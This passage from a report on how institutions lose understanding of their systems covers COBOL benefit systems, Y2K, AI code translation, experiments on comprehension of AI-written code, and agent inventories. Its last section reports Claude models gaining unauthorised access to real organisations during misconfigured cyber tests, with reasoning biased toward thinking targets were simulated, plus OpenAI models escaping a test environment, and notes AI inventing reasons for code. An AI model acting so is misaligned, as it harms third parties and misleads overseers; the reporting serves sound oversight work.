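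Whether the problem is neglect or old technology affects what states should do next. If it is neglect, a state that translates its COBOL into Java and then neglects the Java will be in the same position in 20 years. Two of the eight states GAO examined were already modernising again after upgrades about seven years earlier. The Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) tells states to expect continual change and to modernise in small, separate parts. To separate the effects of neglect and old technology, a researcher would have to compare well-maintained COBOL systems with badly maintained ones, but Navarrete's data record only whether a state used COBOL.

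### Old code is not the same as lost understanding

Navarrete's study moderately supports the claim that states with old benefit systems did worse in a crisis. It offers much less evidence about why, and it does not measure how well staff understood their systems. A state using COBOL may have had a programmer who knew the system thoroughly when a state with new software had nobody who did. Michigan's MiDAS was a new system when it began issuing false accusations of fraud.

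Before the pandemic, COBOL states had a slightly smaller share of very late payments than other states. Their systems handled the usual work well but fell behind when the volume and the rules changed together. This fits the distinction between operating a system and changing it. Poor understanding would produce this pattern, but so would a mainframe without spare capacity or an office without enough staff.

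Modernising can also leave a state with a system it has never understood. All eight states GAO studied used or planned to use contractors to build and maintain their new systems. Officials in two states said their contractors had not learned the state's laws and existing processes. Two states, possibly the same two, could not get their contractors to fix defects after the warranty ran out.

A direct test would need facts that nobody has collected across the states, such as how many employees could safely change the payment program in February 2020, how long similar changes had taken them before, and how many rules they could trace to a law. The systems' weaknesses were already known. In a 2016 survey, 29 of 48 states told GAO that their unemployment systems had significant limitations. Money and attention did not follow, so at that level those responsible did not act on what was known. According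 to the status page for the Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19*, the recommendation to build systems that can manage sudden spikes in claims is still open.

### The year 2000 repair

Institutions have relearned their old code on a very large scale before. Programmers had long saved space by storing years as two digits, so that 1975 became 75. In 2000, a program would subtract 75 from 00 and calculate the age of someone born in 1975 as minus 75. Institutions had to check their programs to find out which would fail, and many of the people who had written them were gone.

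GAO published a guide for federal agencies in 1997 that divided Year 2000 work into five phases: raising awareness, assessing which systems were at risk, repairing them, testing them and putting them back into use. During assessment, agencies had to relearn their own systems by listing every one they ran, finding the source code, searching it for dates and working out which other systems received those dates. Some organisations discovered that they no longer had the source code for programs they used every day.

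Programmers could repair a date in two main ways. Expansion stored all four digits of the year, which was thorough but changed the size of the field, so every program that read it had to change too. Windowing kept the two digits and added a rule for interpreting them, such as reading 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This was cheaper, but it required knowing what each date was for. That rule gives the correct end date for a loan that ends in 2025, but it records a pensioner born in 1925 as born in 2025. It also fails in 2030 unless someone remembers to change it.

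Teams then set the clocks on test computers forward and checked the results. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American business and government would spend about $100 billion on the problem, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. The Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, had started work in 1989 and had more than 30 million lines of code to check, but GAO found in 1997 that the agency's early assessment had left out the systems that state offices used to decide disability claims.

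Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated, since countries that spent much less also had few problems. Both may be partly right, because countries that did little still benefited from large software companies' corrections to their products.

The repair succeeded as relearning partly because the question was narrow. Every team was looking for the same fault, knew the right answer (the day after 31 December 1999 is 1 January 2000) and had a fixed deadline. The teams did not need to find out why a benefit stopped at a certain level of earnings, as long as it still did. Most organisations kept their COBOL systems afterwards. The inventories and the people who had compiled them were a valuable by-product, but 20 years later states were again appealing for programmers, as theories of forgetting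 would predict once the practice stopped. Nobody measured how much knowledge the repair had restored, so how quickly it faded is unknown.

### The plan to move Social Security off COBOL

The Social Security Administration announced a plan in 2017 to replace its core systems. Two years later, GAO found that the plan lacked at least one of three basic elements: milestones, a description of the work, and a decision about what would happen to the old system.

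In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, began pushing to speed up the Social Security Administration's move away from COBOL, according to COINTURK Finance's *DOGE Pushes to Replace COBOL in Social Security Systems Amid Tech Overhaul*. Wired's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Code Base in Months* (Kelly, 2025) reported that the team wanted to finish within months, although the agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL and its 2017 plan had allowed about five years. That May, the Nextgov opinion column *Legacy government systems enter the AI era* (2025) still listed the agency among those running critical systems on COBOL.

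The agency had also announced in February 2025 that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. Canada's experience with Phoenix suggests that this combination is dangerous if the people who leave are the ones who can tell correct payments from incorrect ones. Money is less obviously the constraint, since GAO's *IT Investment Management* (2025) reports that the agency spent about $2.2 billion on IT in fiscal year 2024.

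A schedule of months would have been absurd when programmers had to translate every line themselves, but AI makes it less so, at least for the translation.

### What AI can recover from old code

Tests of AI on COBOL have mostly checked whether a translated program behaves like the original. *Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (Hans, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM tests the output of its own translation tool. The testing software analyses the possible paths through a COBOL program, generates test inputs that follow them, and runs the same tests on the Java version. The researchers built it because they did not think anyone could rely on the translated code unchecked.

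Explanations are harder to score because there is no original to compare them with. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei et al., 2025) reports on two AI agents that worked together to describe 14 open-source COBOL projects, some with files too long for the model to read at once. For whole projects, the explanations conveyed the software's function and purpose in 82% of the cases examined. Purpose here means something like running a payroll. Before a benefits agency changes a deduction, it needs to know why that deduction stops at a particular amount, which the 82% figure does not measure.

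AI models have improved a great deal since those tests. By October 2026, hobbyists were using them to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). Teams of volunteers used to spend years on a single game. The task is harder than translating COBOL in one respect, because a finished game contains only machine instructions, usually without the original names and comments. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that it suits AI agents because software can check each attempt against the original, so an agent can keep trying until the two match.

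AI will therefore probably be able to recover what a benefits system does, but checking the result is still difficult. A Java program cannot match a COBOL program instruction by instruction, so testers compare the results, and a test based on last year's claims will miss any rule those claims did not trigger. For example, the code that adds extra weeks of benefit in a recession may not have run for a decade. Tests generated from the code itself, like IBM's, are a better way to reach such rules.

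### Why the reasons are harder to recover

Even a perfect copy would preserve the original's mistakes. An AI system could flawlessly translate both programs in the invented benefit described earlier, and the new versions could pass every comparison with the originals and still send the claimant her £80 bill. A copy of a video game is correct if it matches the original, but a benefits program has to follow the law.

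An AI model given both the statute and the code could also detect that the two programs use different earnings limits, even without information about how the difference arose. This would make audits like Deloitte's much cheaper, and an agency could repeat them after every amendment.

If someone recorded the reason for a rule, perhaps in a memo, a change request or the minutes of a meeting, AI can search the archives for it faster than any team of people. But even the best model cannot recover a reason that nobody recorded, so AI cannot clear the kind of intent debt that Deloitte found in Australia.

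A model can generate a possible reason for a rule. For the line that rejects claims with no wages, it might generate the explanation that the law covers only employees. That would be a good guess about a program from the 1970s, and it might well be true. But if the agency files the guess as documentation, the next programmer will not be able to tell it from something the original designers wrote. An agency would do better to record separately which rules it has traced to a law, which it has traced to an old decision, and which it cannot trace at all. Officials have to decide afresh what the rules in the last group should be.

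The volunteers who spent years rebuilding a game by hand presumably came to know it very well. 404 Media reported that decomp.dev, a site for this hobby, announced on 15 October 2026 that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. A benefits agency could similarly end up with clean new code and a full set of explanations, but no employee who had needed to work any of it out.

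## Experiments on what people understand when AI does the work

Researchers have begun to test how well people understand work that AI helped them produce. They give participants a task to do with or without AI, then check what each person knows about the result. Most of these experiments involve programmers and last an hour or two.

### Finding errors in your own code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java programming problems, such as converting percentages into grades. Each participant wrote one solution unaided, produced another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third problem. Because of this crossover design, a strong programmer would raise the scores in all three conditions rather than just one. The researchers varied which problem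 went with which condition and did not tell participants beforehand that their understanding would be tested.

They then planted errors in the code, for example by reversing a condition or adding one to a number. Participants had to find four errors in each program they had produced and five in a program they had never seen.

| | Self-written | AI-generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
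| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, adjusted for experience and other factors | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of found errors that people noticed because they remembered the original | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants were 20% faster with code they had written themselves than with AI-generated code, and found 11% more of the errors. But they knew the AI-generated code much better than code they had never seen, so writing prompts and checking the answers had taught them something. Using the AI also saved them about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute of searching. For tasks this small, that trade-off is worthwhile unless a missed error has serious consequences.

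After adjustment, people needed an estimated 22% less time per error in their own code, but the 95% range is wide, from about 1% to 38%. The researchers acknowledge that the test may have measured memory as much as comprehension.

In an unplanned analysis, participants who took most of their code from the chatbot's answers, and who also pasted in the task description instead of writing their own prompts, were much slower to find errors. This result is based on one AI-assisted program per person, and the slower participants may have been weaker programmers who relied on the chatbot more.

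The AI was Qwen3-32B, a small model that the researchers ran themselves with its reasoning mode switched off. When they tested it on the grading problem ten times, its first attempt failed every time, so participants probably had to intervene. Each problem needed only one method, a short block of code that does a single job. A stronger model might leave people with less to correct and so less to learn from, or it might write code closer to what they expect, which would be easier to follow.

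### Learning a tool and building with an agent

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, mostly professionals and freelancers, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them completed two short tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

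The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. Scores differed most on debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Their research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious commercial interest in this result.

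Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested the arrangement closest to today's AI agents in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a tic-tac-toe variant on a five-by-five board. Half had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

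Students who used the agent built more accurate games in less time than those who used the chatbot, but scored worse on 12 questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered large. Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot, but nearly everyone did well with the agent, so a manager who saw only the agent users' finished games could not have told which students understood them.

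All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. The agent users were starting from better programs, which made up for understanding them less. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how accurate the first program was, the agent users did worse.

The largest of these experiments, *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026), found a milder effect. Its 69 participants, including 14 professional developers, did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI. The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it. Participants then answered questions about their code while looking at it. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. After adjustment, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% range 1 to 11).

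That average covers very different results. Undergraduates scored 82% with AI and 85% without. Twelve master's students had to write a set of tests, the task on which AI helped most. Those with AI averaged 55%, and those without it averaged 93%.

### Studies that found little or no difference

In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar program, with and without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Copilot improved their performance but made no significant difference to their comprehension. It seemed to help students find where to make a change and to hurt their ability to explain how the existing code worked, but neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

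*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a more realistic task. Its co-authors include Storey, who proposed the theory of cognitive debt. The researchers asked 21 students to add user registration to a web application with more than 240 files. Eleven could use ChatGPT and ten could not. All of them then tried to add a login feature with no outside help. The researchers measured comprehension with multiple-choice questions and a sketch of how the system's parts fit together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group with ChatGPT averaged 0.59 and the group without it averaged 0.62.

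The researchers also sorted the students by how much they relied on AI. They called eight students "AI-steered" because those students could not consistently understand the system or plan the work without AI. These eight averaged 0.36 on comprehension, compared with about 0.75 for the other 13. None of the eight managed the login feature.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers used the comprehension results, including the sketches, to help decide which group each student belonged in. Three of the eight AI-steered students had been in the group without ChatGPT, so using it during the experiment cannot explain their low scores. Their skills may have been weaker to begin with, or years of relying on AI may have weakened them.

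At least one result favours AI. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), students with access to ChatGPT did no better or worse on conceptual questions after one assignment, and significantly better after another.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. The scores that Alakmeh and colleagues report imply a 95% range for the effect of AI from about 25 points worse to 20 points better, which includes the 17-point loss in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A study of 15 or 21 people can easily miss an effect of that size.

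The studies also tested knowledge of different things. Oertel's and Balepur's participants answered questions about code they had just produced, which a person learns about by writing it. Qiao's and Alakmeh's participants were changing large programs written by other people. Both groups had to read those programs to find their way around, since writing a few new lines by hand teaches a person little about the other 240 files.

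The studies also differed in how much of the work the AI did. Losses in understanding were large when an agent wrote nearly everything, and for the master's students who wrote tests much faster with AI. They were small for undergraduates whose assignments left them few choices about how to write the code. An average over people who use AI in different ways can therefore be close to zero even if some of them learn almost nothing.

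Expecting a test may also affect how much people remember. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), each with 172 people, on handing part of a mental task to an external aid. Doing so improved people's performance at the time, but they remembered less in a surprise test. When the researchers warned people about the test, the loss almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the aid. Both Oertel's and Balepur's teams deliberately gave no warning.

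Together, the results suggest that people usually understand a program less well when AI writes most of it and they have no particular reason to study it.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The programmers had never gained most of the understanding they lacked. Bergh (2026) tested this more directly in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* by questioning students twice. Those who had used ChatGPT recalled 41% immediately after the task, compared with 53% for the others. Both groups lost about the same amount over the next 48 hours.

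Whether people lose a skill they already have is a separate question, which Bainbridge raised about plant operators in 1983. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The study compared only colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

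This was an observational study, so nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. According to the review, the season, an existing trend or a change in the patients could also explain the fall. For example, if staff began to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, fewer of the remaining patients would have them, and the rate would drop even if no doctor had lost skill. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also advises caution. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

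A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
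|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly afterwards. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The adjusted odds in Poland had fallen by 31%, which is outside that range, though the two studies counted different growths.

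The Norwegian trial was also limited because it had no comparison group that never used AI, and because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The experienced doctors did not find more polyps while using AI, so they may never have come to depend on it and may have had little to lose when it was removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better later results for doctors who had trained with AI, but the study covered only six doctors and relied on past records.

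The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is weak, but the programming experiments give much better reason to expect AI to stop people from learning something new.

### Habits that went with better understanding

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people in their AI group and found six ways of working:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
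| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who asked the AI for explanations or asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, which averaged 67%. Those who asked the AI to check the code took the longest and scored the lowest.

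People who checked the code themselves fared better. In the Copilot experiment by Qiao and colleagues, participants with higher comprehension went back 4.7 times as often as the others to look at code they had just written. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, found that those who read AI-generated code carefully reported less automation bias and accepted fewer bugs.

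Balepur and colleagues found a similar pattern among their agent users. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on comprehension, and those who let changes through by typing the next prompt scored 62%. Students who turned the requirements into technical instructions scored 74%, compared with 65% for those who pasted the requirements in. Students whose code was shorter and had fewer comments also tended to understand it better. But even the students who reviewed each file scored lower on average than the chatbot group, who had written their own code.

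None of these studies assigned the habits at random, so part of each difference may be due to who adopted them. The students who approved changes file by file had also done better on a test of web programming before the experiment. The groups were also very small, and the 86% in Shen and Tamkin's experiment is the average for two people.

The randomised results are a safer guide. Making people write the code themselves improved their understanding of it, and warning people of a memory test nearly eliminated the loss of recall from relying on an aid. An employer could use both findings by having staff write the most important parts of a system and telling them in advance that they will have to explain the rest to a colleague without help.

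The cost of using AI may also affect how well people do without it later. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was no longer available, though people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask.

People are at least partly aware of gaps in their understanding. Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding before they searched for errors, and higher ratings were associated with faster searches. In Balepur's study, people who used the agent rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, but still preferred the agent.

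### From individuals to institutions

All of these studies measured individuals, for a few hours in most of the programming experiments and for months in the medical ones. Predicting what AI will do to an institution's understanding over decades requires several further assumptions.

The experiments don't establish that the gap in understanding lasts. Bergh's second test came only two days after the first, and somebody who maintains a program for years may come to understand it, whoever wrote it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the longest study of programmers, used records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 people on Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. A style of practice that resembled AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. That suggests the effect can persist in some people, but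 the study was observational and measured contest skill rather than knowledge of a particular system.

Another assumption is that colleagues do not fill each other's gaps. Suppose a programmer and a colleague who has never seen the code both check it for errors, at the rates in Oertel's experiment. The colleague misses 33% of the errors. If the programmer wrote the code, she misses 11.5%, and together they miss about 4%. If AI wrote it, she misses 20%, and together they miss about 7%. The combined figures assume that their mistakes are unrelated. If both ask the same AI system to explain the code, they may miss the same errors, and the second check will add much less.

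The prediction also depends on employees behaving like the people in the experiments, many of whom were students with no reason to care about a program once the session ended. Staff responsible for a payment system may study it more carefully, or they may study it less because they have a deadline.

The experiments used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not hold for newer tools. Newer agents do more of the work, which should leave people knowing less about it, but they may also be better at explaining it to anyone who asks.

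Finally, applying these findings to institutions means assuming that they will need their own people to understand their systems. If AI can reliably diagnose and repair the code later, a programmer's ignorance of it matters less. But an agency would still need someone who can tell whether the repaired program pays people what they are legally owed.

No existing data can test all of these assumptions together. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure learning but not at the scale on which people now use AI, and that companies' large-scale usage records do not show whether users learned anything.

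## Surveys and field reports on AI agents inside organisations

An organisation that runs AI agents should know how many it has, who is responsible for each, which systems each can reach, and who could explain what each did on a given day. None of this requires reading code. The evidence from 2026 suggests that many organisations have only part of this information.

### What government registers record

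US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, which makes their inventories the best official source. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to do its work. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

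Each entry describes a use case, not an agent, so one entry might cover a single chatbot or several hundred agents that each work for a different employee. Agencies can also report each of 20 common uses of commercial AI products just once, however many offices have them. These uses include planning travel routes, writing code and managing security controls. An agency could therefore comply by reporting AI that changes its network's security settings in one line on a form, unless it considered the use "high-impact", which roughly means that the AI's output is the main basis for an important decision.

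For uses that agencies report individually, the inventory covers the four questions like this:

| Question | Nearest information in the inventory |
|---|---|
| How many agents are there? | The number of use cases |
| Who is responsible for each? | The agency, the office, a contact address and any vendor |
| What can it reach? | Whether the use involves personal data, and which system's security approval covers it; nothing on which systems the AI can change |
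| Who can explain what it did? | For deployed high-impact uses, whether the agency monitors the AI, trains its operators and lets people appeal; nothing on records of its actions |

Two published analyses of the US federal government's own lists of AI use cases differ by nearly 400 on the total for 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives totals of 1,757 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, a rise of 105%, with about half of the 2025 use cases deployed or in a pilot. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, which implies about 2,140 use cases in 2024.

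A longer list of AI uses doesn't necessarily mean more AI. FedScoop reported that NASA listed 425 uses, an increase of roughly 2,260%, which implies about 18 the year before. NASA accounts for more than a fifth of the government-wide increase. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both new uses and better reporting, and also from NASA.

The inventory entries have gaps. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for fiscal year 2022, and two agencies had listed things that were not AI. The 2025 inventory has 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec (2026). Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about managing risk. An official relying on the inventory could not tell whether an empty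 field meant that nobody had tested the system or that someone had tested it and not filled in the form. Contractors had helped to build 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave that detail, so suppliers probably hold some of the missing knowledge, as they did at the Post Office.

### An agency that could not explain its own list

The Small Business Administration, which helps small firms get loans and government contracts, has had more trouble with its inventory than most. GAO's May 2026 audit, *AI in Small Business Contracting*, explains what went wrong each year.

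From 2021 to 2023 the agency published no inventory because officials believed they had nothing to report, but it had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Whoever ran the tool must have known about it, but the chief information officer's staff had not asked other offices what they were using.

In 2024 the agency introduced a central form for reporting uses of AI. It compiled an internal list of 21 uses and said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it did not. When GAO asked why, officials could not say. They also did not know whether the agency had sent the list to OMB or whether any policy had governed the process. Nobody had documented the key decisions, and the staff responsible had left. In February 2026 officials were still working out who should take over the job.

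This is a clear case of lost understanding, because the list and the promise on the website show that somebody once ran the process. The agency no longer knew how it had handled its own reporting, because a few people had left and it lacked notes. That is a fairly modest loss compared with no longer knowing how an AI system makes decisions.

The agency finally published an inventory in March 2026, with seven uses. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reported that the agency's inspector general then found that the list omitted a pilot tool for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the tool high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The managers knew what the tool was for, so better records would not have settled the disagreement. The label matters because an agency that deploys a high-impact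 tool has to report on testing, monitoring and appeals, all of which would have helped the people that Michigan's MiDAS falsely accused. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

### What suppliers disclose about their agents

Most organisations buy their agents, so what they can know depends partly on what the supplier provides. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. Developers had published nothing on 135 of the 240 items concerning safety, evaluation and social impact.

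Some of the gaps affect whether a customer can reconstruct what an agent did. Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of actions and reasoning, and another six gave summarised reasoning without details of the tools used. For many agents sold to businesses, the public documents did not make clear whether a customer could monitor individual tasks. There was no documented way to stop four of the autonomous agents. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

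Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the products, and only four developers sent substantive comments. Paying customers may get better information, and suppliers have had a year to improve. But better documentation would not remove one of the problems they describe, which comes from how companies build these products. On a platform where customers assemble their own agents, the supplier cannot foresee everything customers will connect an agent to, and customers cannot inspect the model inside it. Each side has only part of the explanation for what the agent does, and quite possibly nobody has ever had both parts.

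### What practitioners say about losing track of their code

Software teams have used AI agents more heavily than almost anyone else, and many of their members write about it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), an October study that Storey co-wrote, draws on these accounts. The researchers searched the web for material published between February 2025 and September 2026 and found 135 candidates. They kept 76 after screening for relevance and scoring for qualities such as evidence and objectivity. Of those, 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies or vendors. They then broke each source into individual statements and grouped these by theme.

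In these accounts, a team usually notices nothing while the code works and the tests pass. The gap appears when somebody has to change the code, explain it or repair it in a hurry:

- A developer cannot explain a function that he or she added to the program.
- An incident that would have been "a ten-minute fix" for someone who knew the system takes four hours to investigate.
- Someone asks the AI why the code works as it does, and it makes up a convincing reason.

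Code review suffers too. A reviewer used to learn from the author why a change was necessary, but now the author may not know. Practitioners also report some of the warning signs on Storey's list, such as reluctance to change parts of the system and slow progress by newcomers.

The study's sources mostly describe people accepting code they had never understood, so there was no understanding to lose, although the study's subtitle refers to "the loss of understanding" and several sources talk about erosion. One writer compared this with a senior engineer leaving. Some of what she knew survives in notes, messages and colleagues' memories, but when a session with an AI system ends, the knowledge in it "is simply gone". "Loss" better describes the fading programming skills that other writers worried about.

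Tavantzis and colleagues did not count how often each theme came up, because they wanted to describe practitioners' experiences rather than estimate how common they are. The sources could not have supported such an estimate anyway. The search terms included "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", which would rarely find teams that were not having problems. The sources are also not fully independent. More of them date from March 2026 than from any other month, just after a blog post by Storey had popularised the term "cognitive debt", and many responded to her. The researchers excluded those that only repeated her argument.

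Practitioners have suggested ways to detect when a team no longer understands its systems, such as tracking how long it takes to recover from failures or how often it reverses a change that nobody understood. These measures are indirect, since a slow recovery can have other causes. A more direct suggestion is to take the files that change most often and test, once a quarter, whether two engineers can explain each one. An organisation could test its understanding of its agents in a similar way, by choosing one at random and asking two people what it did last week and why.

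### Surveys and their sponsors

Figures on how many organisations have these problems come mainly from industry surveys. Companies that sell a remedy often pay for these surveys. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's researchers analysed the answers.

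Of the respondents, 68% were highly confident in their view of the agents in their organisation. Yet 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. Since 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have been highly confident and also have discovered an unknown agent.

The Alliance presented finding unknown agents while feeling confident as a contradiction, but it may not be one. A security team that has just searched its systems properly will have found some unknown agents and will have good reason to feel more confident. The announcement's headline, that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, also overstates the result, because the respondents had already found theirs.

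The 82% figure would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the Alliance had chosen its 418 respondents at random. But nothing in the announcement indicates that it did, and people who have had trouble with agents are probably more willing to answer questions about them. If they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 60%, and if they were ten times as likely, it would be about 31%. Around 340 professionals reported finding unknown agents, which is good evidence that such agents are more than a rare accident but poor evidence for any particular percentage of companies.

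Some other answers are hard to take at face value. About 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and none said it had no material effect on the business. Many small incidents do no damage, so respondents may have counted only incidents that caused some.

Respondents most often reported finding unknown agents in internal automation or scripts (51%) and platforms for building on language models (47%), and 40% reported them in workflows that developers had created. This suggests that employees set up many of the agents themselves. If so, somebody in the organisation knew what each of those agents was for, at least at the time, but the security team did not. A register would help the organisation use knowledge it already has. But only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, so some agents may still be running after the person who set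 them up has left. Listing those agents in a register would not recover the knowledge lost when that person left.

A second survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), reports that 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents and another 32% had records that were less up to date. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere the agent ran, 46% could do so in some places, and 16% were unsure. Strata, which commissioned the survey, sells software for managing the identities and permissions of users and agents, so the same caution applies. The two surveys had different respondents, but 68% felt confident in the first and only 21% had a real-time register in the second, which suggests that some of the confidence was poorly founded.

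In the Strata survey, 68% of respondents also rated human approval of agents' actions as essential or very important, but some organisations doubt they can afford it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who told a conference in October that "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted agents to work with minimal privileges and "report back to us", with continuous monitoring of the network. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping people involved. Rojas's remarks don't establish department policy, but if staff adopt his idea, much of what they know about an agent's work will come from the agent.

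### A test environment that was online by mistake

All of this evidence is self-reported by organisations, which can be mistaken about themselves. The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers. It runs these tests without the safeguards that customers get, in environments that are supposed to have no internet connection. A partner company, Irregular, built some of these environments. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. In seven test runs, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

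Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew about the connection. A similar misunderstanding, between lawyers and policy staff, led to the unlawful cancellation of welfare payments in Australia. Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of one of its test environments. Anthropic found three within a day, the earliest from April, and the organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

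Anthropic had to correct itself more than once that summer:

| What Anthropic believed | What it found | How it found out |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines had no internet access | A misconfiguration had connected them | A review in July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| The roughly 141,000 transcripts it had searched covered every test in which a model could have got online | Another batch of tests had also been online, and one from January contained a fourth incident | Staff came across the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator |
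| The models attacked real targets because they believed these were simulated | Their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it | Closer study, including rerunning the models with altered evidence |

After the second correction, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

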